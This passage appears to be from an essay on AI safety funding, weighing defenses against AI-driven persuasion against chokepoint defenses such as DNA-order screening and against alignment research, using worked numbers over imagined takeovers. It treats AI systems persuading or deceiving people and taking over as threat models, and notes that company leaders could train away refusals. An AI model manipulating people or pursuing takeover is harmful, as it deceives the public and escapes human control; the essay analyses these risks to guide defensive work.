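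Many new fields begin small. The Cognitive Security Task Force, now at Stanford University, started as a group of students and researchers in the Bay Area, according to its *Rethinking cognitive security*. MATS, the training program for AI safety researchers, also grew out of a student project. A sensible funder could spend a few million dollars on trials, new organizations, and a salary for someone to manage them, then increase the amount as good projects appeared. That would be far below 20% of all spending, but could be several times what is clearly available now.

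### Political opposition

Persuasion defenses are also easier to attack politically than firewalls. The Trump administration closed the main federal counter-influence offices after accusing them of censorship. A program that the next government abolishes may leave little behind, which lowers the return on funding it.

Steinhardt thinks the political prospects are better than the fate of those offices suggests, because parents could support the work. Child safety advocates were the main group that blocked a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States, and they already care about chatbots that manipulate young people. An independent body that can test a chatbot's effect on teenagers could also test its effect on adults. But child safety campaigners might be satisfied with age checks and parental controls, which would not protect an engineer or a cabinet minister.

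Funders can also choose work that doesn't require anyone to rule on political opinions, such as the persuasion experiments run by Britain's AI Security Institute. A law could require companies to disclose what they reward their models for during training. Private donors also have an advantage, because a new administration can't close a foundation's program as easily as it can close a government office.

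### Defenses that already cover persuasion

Chokepoint defenses stop many plans that depend on persuasion. A cult that uses AI to recruit biologists still needs DNA, and a company that screens orders may refuse to make it. Coefficient Giving's call for biosecurity proposals treats AI both as a tool for human attackers and as a possible danger in its own right, and screening could help in either case. On this view, much of the funding for chokepoint defenses already protects against persuasion.

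Good chokepoint defenses make persuasion defenses less valuable, because some takeovers need both persuasion and technical attacks. Of the 100 imagined takeovers in the discussion of risk shares, 10 need only persuasion, 40 need only technical attacks and 50 need both. A defense that blocks half of all technical attacks stops 45 takeovers. One that blocks half of all persuasion attempts stops 30 on its own, but only 17.5 more if the technical defense is already in place.

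The overlap also reduces what the technical defense adds. It stops 32.5 more takeovers, instead of 45, when the persuasion defense is already in place. And some plans never reach a chokepoint. For example, a political leader who uses a popular chatbot to win over generals and judges doesn't need DNA, stolen passwords or extra computer chips.

Alignment research may be an even better reason not to spend more on defenses against persuasion, because it helps against every route. Private AI safety giving in 2026, excluding the OpenAI Foundation, comes to about $1.6 billion, and explicit grants for both kinds of defense are at most about $30 million of that. Suppose all the rest funds general work that reduces the risk from every route in equal proportion. If persuasion is 20% of the risk, one could credit defenses against it with a fifth of the general money, or about $314 million. They would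 then have about 20% of the total, and the shortage would disappear.

Crediting alignment research as a defense against persuasion is too generous if much of the danger comes from people. A perfectly obedient AI can still deceive the public if its owner wants it to. Suppose total risk is 100 points, with 20 from persuasion and 80 from other routes. People misusing AI account for 15 of the persuasion points and 20 of the others, and AI acting for itself accounts for the remaining 5 and 60. If alignment research halves the risk from AI acting for itself, persuasion falls to 17.5 points and the other routes fall to 50, so persuasion's share of the total rises from 20% to 26%. If most of the persuasion risk came from AI acting for itself, persuasion's share could fall instead.

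Some general work, such as training models to refuse requests to deceive people, would also help against human manipulators. This training protects the public from ordinary customers, but it offers less protection from the leaders of an AI company, who could train a version without the refusals and keep it for themselves.
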